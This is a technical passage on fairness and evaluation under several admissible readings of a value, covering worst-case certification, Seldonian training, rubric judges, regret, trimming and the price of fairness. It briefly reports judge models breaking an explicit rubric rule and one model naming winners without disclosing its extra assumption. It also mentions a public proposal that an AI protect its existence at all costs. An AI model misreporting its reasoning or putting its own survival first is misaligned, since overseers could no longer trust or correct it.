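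The Bonferroni correction, a simpler approach, divides the permitted error equally among the groups. Cherian and Candès improve on it because step 3 accounts for overlap. A person who belongs to a hundred overlapping groups affects all their results together, so those results are not a hundred independent chances of error. In one synthetic example with 4,000 data points, prediction intervals were meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The auditor checked 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input at once and could say with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2.

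The guarantees are exact only in large samples. In another synthetic test, the chance of issuing any false certificate should have been 10%, but it was 17% with 400 data points and 9.5% with 1,600. The method also had low power in small samples. In a test where the model's errors varied more for some inputs than for others, it certified 14.5% of the ranges it should have when given 100 data points, and 70.9% when given 1,600.

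Their audit of COMPAS shows how much the verdict depends on the reading. Under predictive parity, they certified that black defendants labelled high-risk were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label, so the label was not less accurate for black defendants. When they compared false positive rates, they flagged younger black defendants, and nearly every group of defendants under 25, for rates more than five percentage points above average. They tolerated more errors in the flags than in the certificates, letting about 10% of the flags be false on average, because they judged that wrongly certifying a system as fair does more damage than wrongly flagging it.

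An auditor with no list of groups can instead estimate the average error in the worst-off subpopulation of a given size. This is the CVaR measure from distributionally robust training, applied to a finished system. It works better on the expected error for each kind of person than on individual mistakes. Suppose four equally large kinds of customer have expected error rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 20%. The worst-off half of the customers then has an average error rate of 13%. Applied to individual mistakes, CVaR would double the overall error rate of 8% to 16%, no matter which customers the errors affected. The auditor should estimate the expected errors on one part of the data and measure the worst half on another, since otherwise the largest estimates would again be too large.

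### Algorithms that can return no solution

A developer can also build the certificate into training. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues provide software for this in *Seldonian Toolkit*. The user writes each requirement as an inequality, for example that the positive rates for men and women differ by at most 0.15, and chooses an acceptable probability $\delta$ of violating it. The algorithm splits the data into candidate data and safety data. It uses the candidate data to train one model that performs well and seems likely to meet the requirements, then tests that model on the held-out safety data. If the test shows with enough confidence that the model meets every requirement, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

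A user with ten readings can test each at level $\delta$ without a multiple-testing correction, by the same reasoning as for the intersection-union test. A model that violates even one reading passes all ten tests with probability at most $\delta$.

In an example with synthetic house prices, Hoag and colleagues required similar accuracy in two zip codes. Standard linear regression violated this requirement every time, while the Seldonian models never did. However, the Seldonian models were less accurate overall, and the algorithm needed about 1,000 data points before it could return one with confidence. The choice of statistical bound affects how much data the safety test needs. Hoeffding's inequality, which the toolkit can use, adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed failure rate. With no observed failures, certifying a 5% tolerance at $\delta = 0.05$ takes 600 cases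 with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 59 using the exact calculation.

For the lending example, with a tolerance of 0.10 under all three readings, the right output might well be "No Solution Found". A minimax algorithm would instead return the classifier with the smallest worst gap, and a hurried developer might deploy it even though it fails the requirements. But a developer can't tell from "No Solution Found" alone whether the requirements contradict each other or there are too few data, and collecting more data helps only in the second case.

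A developer also must not keep retraining and testing on the same safety data until a model passes. If 20 unacceptable models each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

### A winner only when every weighting agrees

Evaluators often compare two systems instead of certifying one. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, apply a similar standard to this task, which they call identified-first evaluation. A rubric lists several criteria, and $x_k$ is response A's score minus response B's on criterion $k$. The rubric may leave the weights partly open, so let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of weightings it allows. The possible differences in overall score fill the interval

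$$\Big[\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k,\ \ \max_{w\in\mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k\Big].$$

A wins if the whole interval is above zero, and B wins if it is all below zero. Otherwise, the evaluator declares no winner. In the paper's example, someone asks how to get to campus. Response A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while B picks one option and is brief. Depending on the weights, A's advantage ranges from +0.40 to −0.40, so the rubric does not settle which is better.

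Pan and colleagues' criteria are separate qualities, such as completeness and brevity, but the formula should also work for readings measured on a common scale, though this is an inference. In the lending example, the perfect classifier's advantage over the five-swap classifier is −0.10 under demographic parity, +0.10 under equal opportunity and +0.20 under predictive parity. If any weights are allowed, the interval for its weighted advantage runs from −0.10 to +0.20 and neither classifier wins, whereas the minimax rule picks the five-swap one. If everybody agrees that demographic parity deserves at most 40% of the weight, the interval runs from +0.02 to +0.20, and the perfect classifier wins under every allowed weighting.

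Pan and colleagues tested whether language models respect this limit when they act as judges. They gave six open-weight models exact scores on five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one response was better on some criterion and worse on none. The rule explicitly prohibited weights, priorities and majority votes. All six models correctly judged every control pair, in which one response was clearly better or the two were equal. But on 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they chose a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and that response was always better on more criteria, so the models had in effect used the prohibited majority vote.

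These judges had no reasoning step, or had it switched off. In a related test, models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Reasoning did not help as much when the rubric had no rule for settling conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol named no unsupported winners in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs when it had the explicit rule, but it named 176 when the rubric left the trade-offs open. In 119 of those, it did not mention the extra assumption it needed to reach a verdict.

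Applications that need a decision can openly narrow the range of weights, but this leads to more errors. Pan and colleagues tried this on 30,425 human comparisons with four criteria. Requiring one response to be at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one settled 78.0% of the comparisons. Limiting each criterion's weight to between 0.20 and 0.40 settled another 756, which raised the share to 80.5%. The added verdicts disagreed with the human raters' overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the original ones. On earlier calibration data, the combined rule had passed a test for at most 2.5% disagreement, even though the added verdicts would have failed it on their own, with an upper bound of 5.7% on their disagreement rate.

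### When a rater accepts more than one reading

All of these guarantees assume that someone can score each case correctly. Pan and colleagues found that the scores matter even when the rule is applied perfectly. Verdicts based on a rater's own scores on the criteria disagreed with that rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time. This rose to 28.8% when the other raters' average scores were used instead.

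The difficulty is greater when a single rater thinks two answers are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such a task indeterminate. Developers usually check a judge model by comparing its ratings with those of human raters, who usually have to pick one answer, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

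Forced choices can hide the difference between disagreement and ambiguity. Suppose every rater thinks both answers are reasonable for one comment and, when forced to choose, picks "toxic" 30% of the time. For a second comment, 30% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable and the rest think only "not toxic" is. Both comments get 30% "toxic" votes, but all raters accept a reading under which the first comment is toxic, while only 30% accept one for the second. If those readings are admissible, a worst-case standard has to treat the first comment as a failure, but the forced choices do not contain the information needed to identify it as one.

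Guerdan and colleagues write the relationship for item $i$ as

$$O_i = F_i\, E_i\, \theta_i^{*}.$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ gives the share of raters who would consistently endorse each set of answers, $E_i$ describes their mistakes, $F_i$ describes how they choose one answer from a set, and $O_i$ is the resulting distribution of forced choices. Recovering the raters' actual views means undoing both the mistakes and the forced choice. The model assumes that all raters make mistakes in the same way and choose from a set in the same way. This is convenient but doubtful if, say, some raters always choose "toxic" to be safe.

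How a developer checks judges can change which one they trust. Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial language models to rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge they selected with the usual forced-choice checks performed 34% worse than the one they selected after accounting for indeterminacy.

A judge's errors also weaken the certificate. If the judge misses half of all failures under some reading, 59 cases with no recorded failure show only that the true failure rate is at most about 10%, not 5%. The developer would need 119 such cases to certify the original 5% limit. The developer must also know what share of failures the judge misses, which requires human ratings collected separately for that reading.

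## How one bad reading can decide the result

A judge that overlooks failures can let a bad system pass. A judge that reports failures where there are none can make a good system fail, and errors under a single reading are enough. For any admissible set $R$ and any additional reading $s$,

$$\max_{r\in R\cup\{s\}}L_r(h)\;\ge\;\max_{r\in R}L_r(h).$$

Adding a reading can raise a system's worst-case loss but never lower it, so a new reading can turn a pass into a fail but not the reverse. Adding an exact copy of a reading changes nothing, because repeating a number in a list doesn't change the list's maximum. The lender who lowered an average gap by adding near-duplicates couldn't lower the worst-case loss that way, but anyone who can add one sufficiently demanding reading can make a system fail.

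A reading may not deserve that veto, for several reasons.

| Problem | Example for a rule against harm | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is mistaken | It counts any mention of a medicine as harm | Compare it with the rule's text and purpose |
| The reading is sound, but its scores are noisy | The judge flags 10% of harmless replies | Check a sample of the labels by hand |
| No system can satisfy it | It counts both answering and declining a medical question as harm | Look for any system that passes, however useless |
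| Someone added it to get a particular result | A company proposes it after learning that a competitor's system fails it | Record who proposed it and which scores they had seen |

These problems can produce similar scores. If the judge flags 10% of harmless replies, a system that never does harm still appears to fail 10% of the time, so with a 5% tolerance the reading looks impossible to satisfy. A reading proposed for strategic reasons may also be sound, in which case the proposer's motive is no reason to reject it.

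### Ten readings and two systems

Suppose a developer scores two chatbots under ten readings of harmlessness. Chatbot A fails 2% of cases under nine of them and 40% under the tenth. Chatbot B fails 6% under those nine and 30% under the tenth. The tenth reading is faulty, but the developer doesn't know that. The choice between the chatbots depends on how the developer combines the scores.

| Score to minimize | System A | System B | Choice |
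|---|---|---|---|
| Largest failure rate (minimax) | 40% | 30% | B |
| Largest regret | 10 points | 4 points | B |
| Average of the worst two readings | 21% | 18% | B |
| Average of the worst three | 14.7% | 14% | B |
| Average of the worst four | 11.5% | 12% | A |
| Average of the worst five | 9.6% | 10.8% | A |
| Average of all ten | 5.8% | 8.4% | A |
| Largest rate after dropping each system's worst reading | 2% | 6% | A |

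Minimax picks B, although B fails three times as often as A under every sound reading. At a tolerance of 5%, A would pass under nine readings and B under none. (Identified-first evaluation would name no winner if it allowed any weights, since each system is better under some reading.)

### Minimax regret

One remedy is to compare each loss with the best that any available system achieves under the same reading:

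$$\min_h\,\max_{r\in R}\Big[L_r(h)-\min_{h'}L_r(h')\Big].$$

Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023) note in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* that this avoids a problem with the plain worst-case rule, which tends to concentrate on situations where every option does badly.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. A model must guess the average value in two populations, and its loss is the squared error. In the first population the value is always 0.1, and in the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model can guess only 0.3 or 0.6.

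| Guess | Loss, first population | Loss, second population | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimax gives 0.6, which reduces the loss by 0.03 in the second population, where 0.25 of the loss is pure noise, but increases it by 0.21 in the first. Minimizing the maximum regret gives 0.3. By the same arithmetic, using regret should help when a reading is noisy or impossible to satisfy, provided the problem affects all systems about equally.

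Regret does not help in the ten-reading example. System B fails 30% of the time under the faulty reading, which gives A a regret of 10 points there. B's largest regret is 4 points, so regret also picks B. If B's failure rate under that reading were 39%, A's largest regret would be only 1 point and regret would pick A, while minimax would still pick B. Regret therefore gives little protection against a mistaken or strategic reading that favours one system.

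Regret's other weakness is that adding a system nobody would use can change the result. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, with numbers slightly simplified, model 1 has losses of 0 and 1 in two populations, model 2 has 0.50 and 0.90, and model 3 has 0.51 and 0.40. Minimax sensibly picks model 3. Regret picks model 2, because model 1's loss of 0 raises model 3's largest regret to 0.51, just above model 2's 0.50. Without model 1, regret would also pick model 3. The same can happen with the chatbots. Suppose B fails 39% of the time under the tenth reading, and someone adds a system that never fails under that reading but fails half the time under the other nine. The largest regrets become 40 points for A, 39 for B and 48 for the new system, so the choice switches from A back to B.

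Lei and colleagues also consider maximizing the smallest gain over a baseline, such as the system already in use. This rule is cautious in a different way. Switching from B to A makes things 10 points worse under the tenth reading, and switching from A to B makes things 4 points worse under the other nine, so the rule keeps whichever system the developer already runs.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) is the closest study to readings of a value. Its method chooses the plan that minimizes the largest regret over all the reward functions that fit what a user has said so far, then asks yes-or-no questions to narrow the set. The best way of choosing questions focused on rewards that were still very uncertain and that strongly affected either the current plan or the adversary's. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably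 optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about two-thirds of the uncertainty unresolved. In a larger test about allocating computing resources, it asked about only 12% of the possible rewards, while a similar method based on maximin asked about 68%. Exact calculation was practical only for small problems, but an approximation worked well.

The worst-case calculation may therefore be better used to find the reading that decides the result, so that people can examine it. In the ten-reading example, the developer should check the tenth reading first, because removing any one of the other nine would not change the minimax choice. The analogy is imperfect because Regan and Boutilier assume that one true reward function exists and that the user can answer questions about it. When people disagree about what harmlessness means, there may be no such function to find.

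### Trimming the worst reading

Trimming discards the highest losses before finding the worst case. Applied to readings, the simplest version uses the second-largest loss, $L_{(2)}(h)$, instead of the largest. The published methods trim examples rather than readings, because mislabelled examples often have high losses and worst-case training gives them extra weight.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem on the COMPAS data in *DORO*. Without group labels, distributionally robust training was less accurate than average-loss training and very unstable. It became stable and accurate after they removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training records in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 that a newly trained model fitted worst. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, robust training got much worse, while average-loss training got only slightly worse.

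Labeling the groups may not solve this. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that wrong labels can make many methods for ignoring misleading clues perform much worse, with or without group labels.

The method in *DORO* assumes that a share $\epsilon$ of the data may be bad. It solves

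$$\min_\theta\;\min_{P'}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q(P')}\mathbb E_{z\sim Q}[\ell(\theta;z)],$$

where $P'$ ranges over what can remain after removing a share $\epsilon$ of the training data, and $\mathcal Q(P')$ is the uncertainty set around it. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch by loss, discards the top $\epsilon$ and applies the robust objective to the rest. Take the five losses used earlier to illustrate CVaR: 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The worst two average 0.8. If we first discard the 1.0, the worst two of the remaining four average 0.4.

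Zhai and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on three datasets.

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| Worst share of examples (CVaR) | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR after trimming | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

Trimming helped in every case, though on CivilComments the confidence intervals of the three methods overlap. It also made training on CelebA steadier, but worst-group accuracy still varied about twice as much between rounds of training as with average-loss training. All the methods used group labels on validation data to choose the final model and its settings, so the results do not show how well trimming works when no group labels are available.

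On CelebA, trimming 0.5% of the data worked best, and trimming much more lowered worst-group accuracy. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so trimming 1% could in principle discard every example from the group that most needed protection.

This is the main objection to trimming, and it is more serious for readings. Suppose the first nine readings in the ten-reading example count physical harm in slightly different ways, and the tenth, which counts humiliation, is sound after all. System A then humiliates users in 40% of conversations, but trimming gives it a score of 2%, and the score would still be 2% if A humiliated every user. A developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the tenth reading is a mistake or the only one that represents a minority's complaint.

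*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) partly addresses this problem for data. It argues that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, while examples from neglected groups have consistently high ones. Its method of emphasizing high-loss examples still did better than emphasizing random ones when 10% or 20% of an image dataset was mislabelled. This conflicts with the COMPAS result, and the comparison did not measure accuracy for minority groups. The approach also does not help with a mistaken reading, whose losses would be consistently high for the same reason as a neglected group's.

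The algorithm also has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend the approach to losses that depend on several people at once, such as the standard loss for predicting how long patients survive. For ordinary losses, their formula reduces to trimming followed by CVaR. In simulations with outliers, their training stayed stable where an earlier robust method's did not, and worst-group performance improved substantially on two real datasets. Many fairness readings compare groups and so also depend on several people at once. This version may suit them better, but these studies did not test that.

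A small set of trustworthy labels makes it easier to tell mislabelled examples from examples of groups the model has neglected. Jo and colleagues build a reference set from validation data with correct labels and known groups, giving more weight to the minority groups. They then weight each training example by its similarity to the reference examples of its class, rather than by its loss. The weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $f_i$ is low if the example is similar and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. The method did well even when the mislabelling was concentrated in minority groups. For a noisy reading, the equivalent would be a sample of cases that people had carefully labelled under that reading. The sample would reveal a judge that applied the reading badly, but it could not show whether the reading itself was reasonable.

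### Averaging the worst few readings

A gentler remedy is to average the $k$ largest losses:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}L_{(i)}(h),\qquad L_{(1)}(h)\ge L_{(2)}(h)\ge\dots\ge L_{(m)}(h).$$

With $k=1$ this is the maximum, and with $k=m$ it is the ordinary average. It is CVaR applied to readings instead of examples. A quantile rule uses only $L_{(k)}(h)$. If there are ten readings, for example, requiring $L_{(2)}(h)\le\tau$ means a system must pass at least nine of them.

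Complete failure under one reading still raises the average over the worst $k$ readings, whereas a quantile rule can ignore it. But someone has to choose $k$. In the ten-reading example, the worst $k$ failure rates add up to $40+2(k-1)$ points for A and $30+6(k-1)$ for B, so B has the lower total for $k$ up to 3 and A has the lower total from 4 onwards. The meaning of harmlessness doesn't determine whether the developer should use 3 or 4, and anyone who has seen the scores can choose the value that gives the result they want.

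Unlike the maximum, these rules can also give a different result when a reading is duplicated. Suppose the proposer of the faulty reading submits it in three slightly different wordings, bringing the total to twelve readings. Averaging the worst five now gives 24.8% for A and 20.4% for B, so the choice changes from A to B. Dropping each system's worst reading no longer helps either, because two copies remain. Trimming and averaging therefore make sense only after someone has merged the near-duplicates, and identifying them takes judgement.

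### Penalizing lopsided weights

A developer can also limit how much weight the adversary puts on one reading. The usual method subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's weights $w$ and equal weights $u$:

$$\max_w\Big[\sum_{r}w_rL_r(h)-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,u)\Big]=\lambda\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_r e^{L_r(h)/\lambda}\Big).$$

The adversary's best weights are proportional to $e^{L_r(h)/\lambda}$. The result approaches the maximum as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and the average as $\lambda$ grows. For the chatbots, $\lambda=0.1$ gives scores of 0.188 for A and 0.129 for B, so B wins. With $\lambda=0.3$, the scores are 0.088 and 0.095, so A wins. When the adversary faces system A, it puts 83% of the weight on the faulty reading at $\lambda=0.1$ and 28% at $\lambda=0.3$. The penalty reduces the influence of the faulty reading without removing it,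 and does the same to a sound minority reading. Duplicate readings also affect the result, because equal weights depend on how many readings there are.

The best experimental evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict labels for hidden parts of a recording. Four randomly generated codebooks each labelled the same recordings differently, and each codebook counted as a group. This is unusually close to having several readings of a value, since the groups contain the same data and differ only in how they score it. The researchers then trained the model to transcribe speech in five languages.

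| Weights on the four codebooks | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 8.9% |
| Worst case, no penalty | 9.1% |
| Worst case, $\lambda=0.5$ | 8.6% |
| Worst case, $\lambda=1.0$ | 8.4% |
| Worst case, $\lambda=1.5$ | 8.6% |

Without the penalty, training did worse than with equal weights. In one step that Khan and colleagues show, the adversary put all its weight on a codebook with a loss of 3.35, although the others had losses of 3.29 to 3.31. In a step from a model trained with the penalty, the weights ranged only from 0.23 to 0.28. The gains with the penalty are small, but they appear at every penalty strength tested. The analogy with readings is limited because each codebook had its own output layer, so the model could satisfy all four at once, and because the word error rate measures how useful the model is later, not how well it does on the worst codebook.

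A medical study is much weaker evidence, although its title emphasizes the penalty. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) sorted chest scans into eight groups by sex and diagnosis, and the smallest group had five training scans. At penalty strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the average accuracy score for men and women was 0.804, 0.759, 0.787, 0.815 and 0.787. These differences probably come from random variation between runs, since a real effect would probably be less erratic. The penalty as written in the paper also cannot change what the model learns, because it depends only on the group weights and the rule for updating those weights leaves it out.

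Noise can also do lasting damage because the weights in group DRO build up over time. One falsely high loss keeps a group's weight high until the other groups have accumulated comparable losses. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, saw this while training one small language model to imitate separate experts in mathematics, coding and following instructions. A brief burst in the coding loss raised the weight on coding from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high until training ended, even after coding had stopped being the worst subject. The worst subject changed 52 times in 145 steps. On more than half of the steps outside the bursts, the gap between the worst two subjects was smaller than the typical noise.

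Their solution has several parts. It makes the weights less responsive when differences are within the noise, limits how far any one measurement can depart from the recent median, and recalculates the weights afresh at each update. It also changes the definition of the worst case. With $\ell_d$ as the smoothed loss on subject $d$, $\ell_d^{*}$ as its lowest value so far and $p_d$ as a starting weight based on recent progress, the final weights are roughly

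$$q_d\propto p_d\,e^{\eta h_d},\qquad h_d=\min\!\Big(\log\frac{\ell_d}{\ell_d^{*}},\,\log\kappa\Big).$$

A subject gains weight only if its performance has fallen below its own best level, and $\kappa$ caps the gain. The researchers tested the method by inserting a one-step spike of 64 times the normal loss. After 40 steps, the weights were still off by 0.027 without the limit on single measurements, and by 0.002 with it. The full method scored 26.7% on a mathematics test, against 23.9% for ordinary group DRO, and did better on five of the six tests.

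Applied to readings, the new definition of the worst case would stop giving weight to a reading that no system can satisfy, because the model never gets better or worse under it. But the definition would also give no extra weight to the reading that counts humiliation if a model has always humiliated its users, because that model has never done better.

Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, study a very simple model, a single artificial neuron, with an optional penalty on uneven group weights. They prove that even if the labels contain arbitrary errors, their efficient algorithm finds a solution whose worst-case performance is within a constant factor of the best possible. A system could satisfy such a bound and still fail to meet a fixed tolerance.

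### Deciding which readings to admit

These remedies all work on the scores, which do not show whether a reading is reasonable, so people have to decide that before scoring begins. The three conditions that He and colleagues set for a reasonable interpretation would exclude the reading that counts any mention of a medicine as harm. But their experiments show how much interpreters who seem reasonable still disagree.

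The five judge models first applied all 56 rules to chatbot replies from 1,000 real conversations, then applied the five most disputed rules to 5,000. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy:

$$D(s)=-\sum_y P_s(y)\log_2P_s(y),$$

where $P_s(y)$ is the share of interpreters who reach judgement $y$ about conversation $s$. The entropy is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

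For two rules, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one of five models disagreed with the others in more than 85% of the conversations. If we treat each model's interpretation as an admissible reading, every disputed reply fails under at least one of the five readings, so more than 17% of all replies (a fifth of 85%) must fail under the strictest one. A system with those replies could not pass a worst-case test at any ordinary tolerance.

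He and colleagues then gave all five judges the same interpretive strategy. They adapted twelve strategies from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. The judges disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no strategy, but which strategies reduced disagreement depended on the rule. The researchers chose the twelve informally, and in exploratory tests four of them often accounted for most of the variation. An admissible set with all twelve might therefore contain many near-duplicates, which would distort any method that counts readings.

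Their other approach rewrites the rule itself. Its stated goal is again a minimax problem:

$$C^{*}=\arg\min_C\Big[\max_s D_C(s)+\lambda\,\Omega(C)\Big],$$

where $C$ is the wording and $\Omega$ penalizes undesirable changes, such as long edits. In practice, the method minimized average disagreement over a small set of disputed conversations. One language model proposed new wordings, and another judged the conversations under each of the twelve strategies. The table shows average disagreement on 5,000 new conversations.

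| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
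| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The drop in disagreement is impressive, and most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. A cake recipe clearly complies with the new rule because it does not condone torture, but under a strict reading it violates the old one because it does not oppose torture. Some of the new agreement may therefore come from rewording that trims away the strictest reading. He et al. acknowledge that the method does not guarantee that a revised rule matches what its author intended.

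They also describe how courts deal with defective laws, and the doctrines correspond quite well to the problems with readings. Courts can disregard a provision if applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse, and the same test can be used for mistaken readings. They can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague to guide behaviour, and a reading that judges cannot score consistently has much the same defect. If two provisions adopted together truly contradict each other, courts may give effect to neither. Dropping both of two contradictory readings would make it possible to satisfy the rest, but it would also let someone remove a sound reading by proposing its opposite.

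None of these doctrines identifies a strategic reading. In a public exercise that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 US adults submitted more than 1,100 statements for an AI constitution. Despite screening, these included a proposal that the AI must protect its existence at all costs. He and colleagues warn that such exercises need institutions that can distinguish bad-faith submissions from legitimate minority views. A popularity threshold would remove many of both, and a worst-case standard exists partly to protect those minority views.

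### When a model picks one reading by itself

The opposite failure is to consider too few readings without noticing. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model applies one meaning of a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally debate its meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". Instead of reviewing each book, it asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue, so the model's interpretation helped decide which books stayed.

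They separate ambiguity from vagueness, which helps in building an admissible set. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it has several distinct meanings, each of which can be a reading. It is also vague, because even someone who counts only emotional harm must decide how much distress is enough. A model can hide the ambiguity by leaving out the other meanings, and the vagueness by giving a borderline case a confident label.

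Their paper is a conceptual analysis with examples, so it does not measure how often this happens. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest it could be common in automated evaluation. Without instructions, all five judge models leaned towards broad interpretations on average, but for a few rules most of them leaned towards narrow ones. A developer who uses one such judge has an admissible set with a single reading, which nobody chose and which may change from rule to rule. A good score from that judge could look like a worst-case pass even though the system was tested under only one interpretation.

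Using several judges only partly solves the problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that different models may resolve ambiguous terms in the same way, so a panel can agree because its members overlook the same readings. A safer approach is to write out each admissible reading, have the judge score every case under one reading at a time, and keep the scores separate. The developer still has to check that the judge applies the reading it was given, since models do not always follow the interpretive strategy that a prompt specifies.

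## What worst-case guarantees cost

If a developer insists that a system pass under every reading, the system may perform worse on average, be less useful, and need more data, labelling and computation.

### Average performance

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, prove how much average performance can fall when someone divides resources among $n$ parties. Each party's result is a utility $u_j$, a number that is never negative, where higher is better. The efficient choice maximizes the total utility. The max-min choice follows the lexicographic rule, raising the lowest utility first, then the second lowest, and so on. The price of fairness is the share of the total that the max-min choice gives up:

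$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{highest total}-\text{total under max-min}}{\text{highest total}}\;\le\;1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The bound is 11% for two parties, 44% for five and 67% for ten.

It rests on the assumptions that every party has the same highest achievable utility, which we can set to 1, and that the set of achievable utilities is convex and compact. Convex means that mixing two achievable outcomes gives another achievable outcome, and compact means that the set is bounded and includes its boundary.

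The proof uses the adversary's weights again. Let $\varphi$ be the highest utility that everyone can have at once, so the max-min total is at least $n\varphi$. By convexity, there are non-negative weights that add up to one and give no achievable outcome a weighted total above $\varphi$. Since each party could reach 1, none of these weights can exceed $\varphi$. In any outcome, the parties' shortfalls from 1 therefore have a weighted total of at least $1-\varphi$, and a plain total of at least $(1-\varphi)/\varphi$. The highest total is then at most

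$$n-\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}=n+1-\frac{1}{\varphi}.$$

The max-min choice keeps at least $n\varphi$ divided by this amount. That fraction is smallest at $\varphi=2/(n+1)$, where it equals $4n/(n+1)^2$.

Ordinary problems can reach the bound. In one of Bertsimas and colleagues' examples, a network has three links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. Three users each need a different link, and two users each need all three. Giving each link to the user who needs only that link produces a total of 3. The max-min choice gives all five users 1/3 each, for a total of 5/3, which is 44% less.

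Without convexity, the loss in total utility can approach 100% even for two parties. If the only options give them (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.05, 0.05), the max-min choice is the third, which loses 90% of the total. Tossing a coin between the first two would lose nothing and give each party 0.5 on average, but one of them would still end up with 0. The guarantee is also weaker when the parties' maximums are unequal. If one party can reach 1 and the other only 0.5, Bertsimas and colleagues' bound on the loss rises from 11% to 33%. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) gives a tight bound for such cases.

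The same formula should apply to readings if each reading counts as a party, although this is an inference. If we define utility in the lending example as one minus the gap, the perfect classifier has a total utility of 2.7 over the three readings, and the five-swap classifier has 2.5. The second total is 7% lower, well within the 25% limit for three parties, although these classifiers do not form a convex set. The bound limits only the loss in average compliance, not the number of wrong decisions, and the five-swap classifier makes ten.

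Experiments usually report the cost in accuracy or a similar measure. These are some of the results from earlier sections.

| Experiment | Improvement | Cost in overall performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, caps under three readings of fairness | demographic parity gap cut from 0.021 to 0.011 | AUC down from 0.832 to 0.831 |
| Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO on MultiNLI | worst group's accuracy up from 66.0% to 77.7% | under 3 points of accuracy |
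| Hu and colleagues, reweighting income classes on Adult | worst-case error down from 30.4% to 19.1% | error up from 15.3% to 18.7% |
| Diana and colleagues, tightening a COMPAS cap | limit on false positive rates cut from 5% to zero | error up from 39% to 44% |
| Martinez and colleagues, MIMIC-III | worst group's accuracy up from 19.0% to 72.6% | accuracy down from 89.5% to 76.2% |

Worst-case guarantees tend to reduce overall performance only slightly when one model can serve everyone. On MultiNLI, the correct answer doesn't depend on the misleading words, so a model that ignores them can do well on every group and loses only the accuracy it gained from them. The hospital model could not distinguish patients as cleanly, so identifying more of those who would die meant more false alarms.

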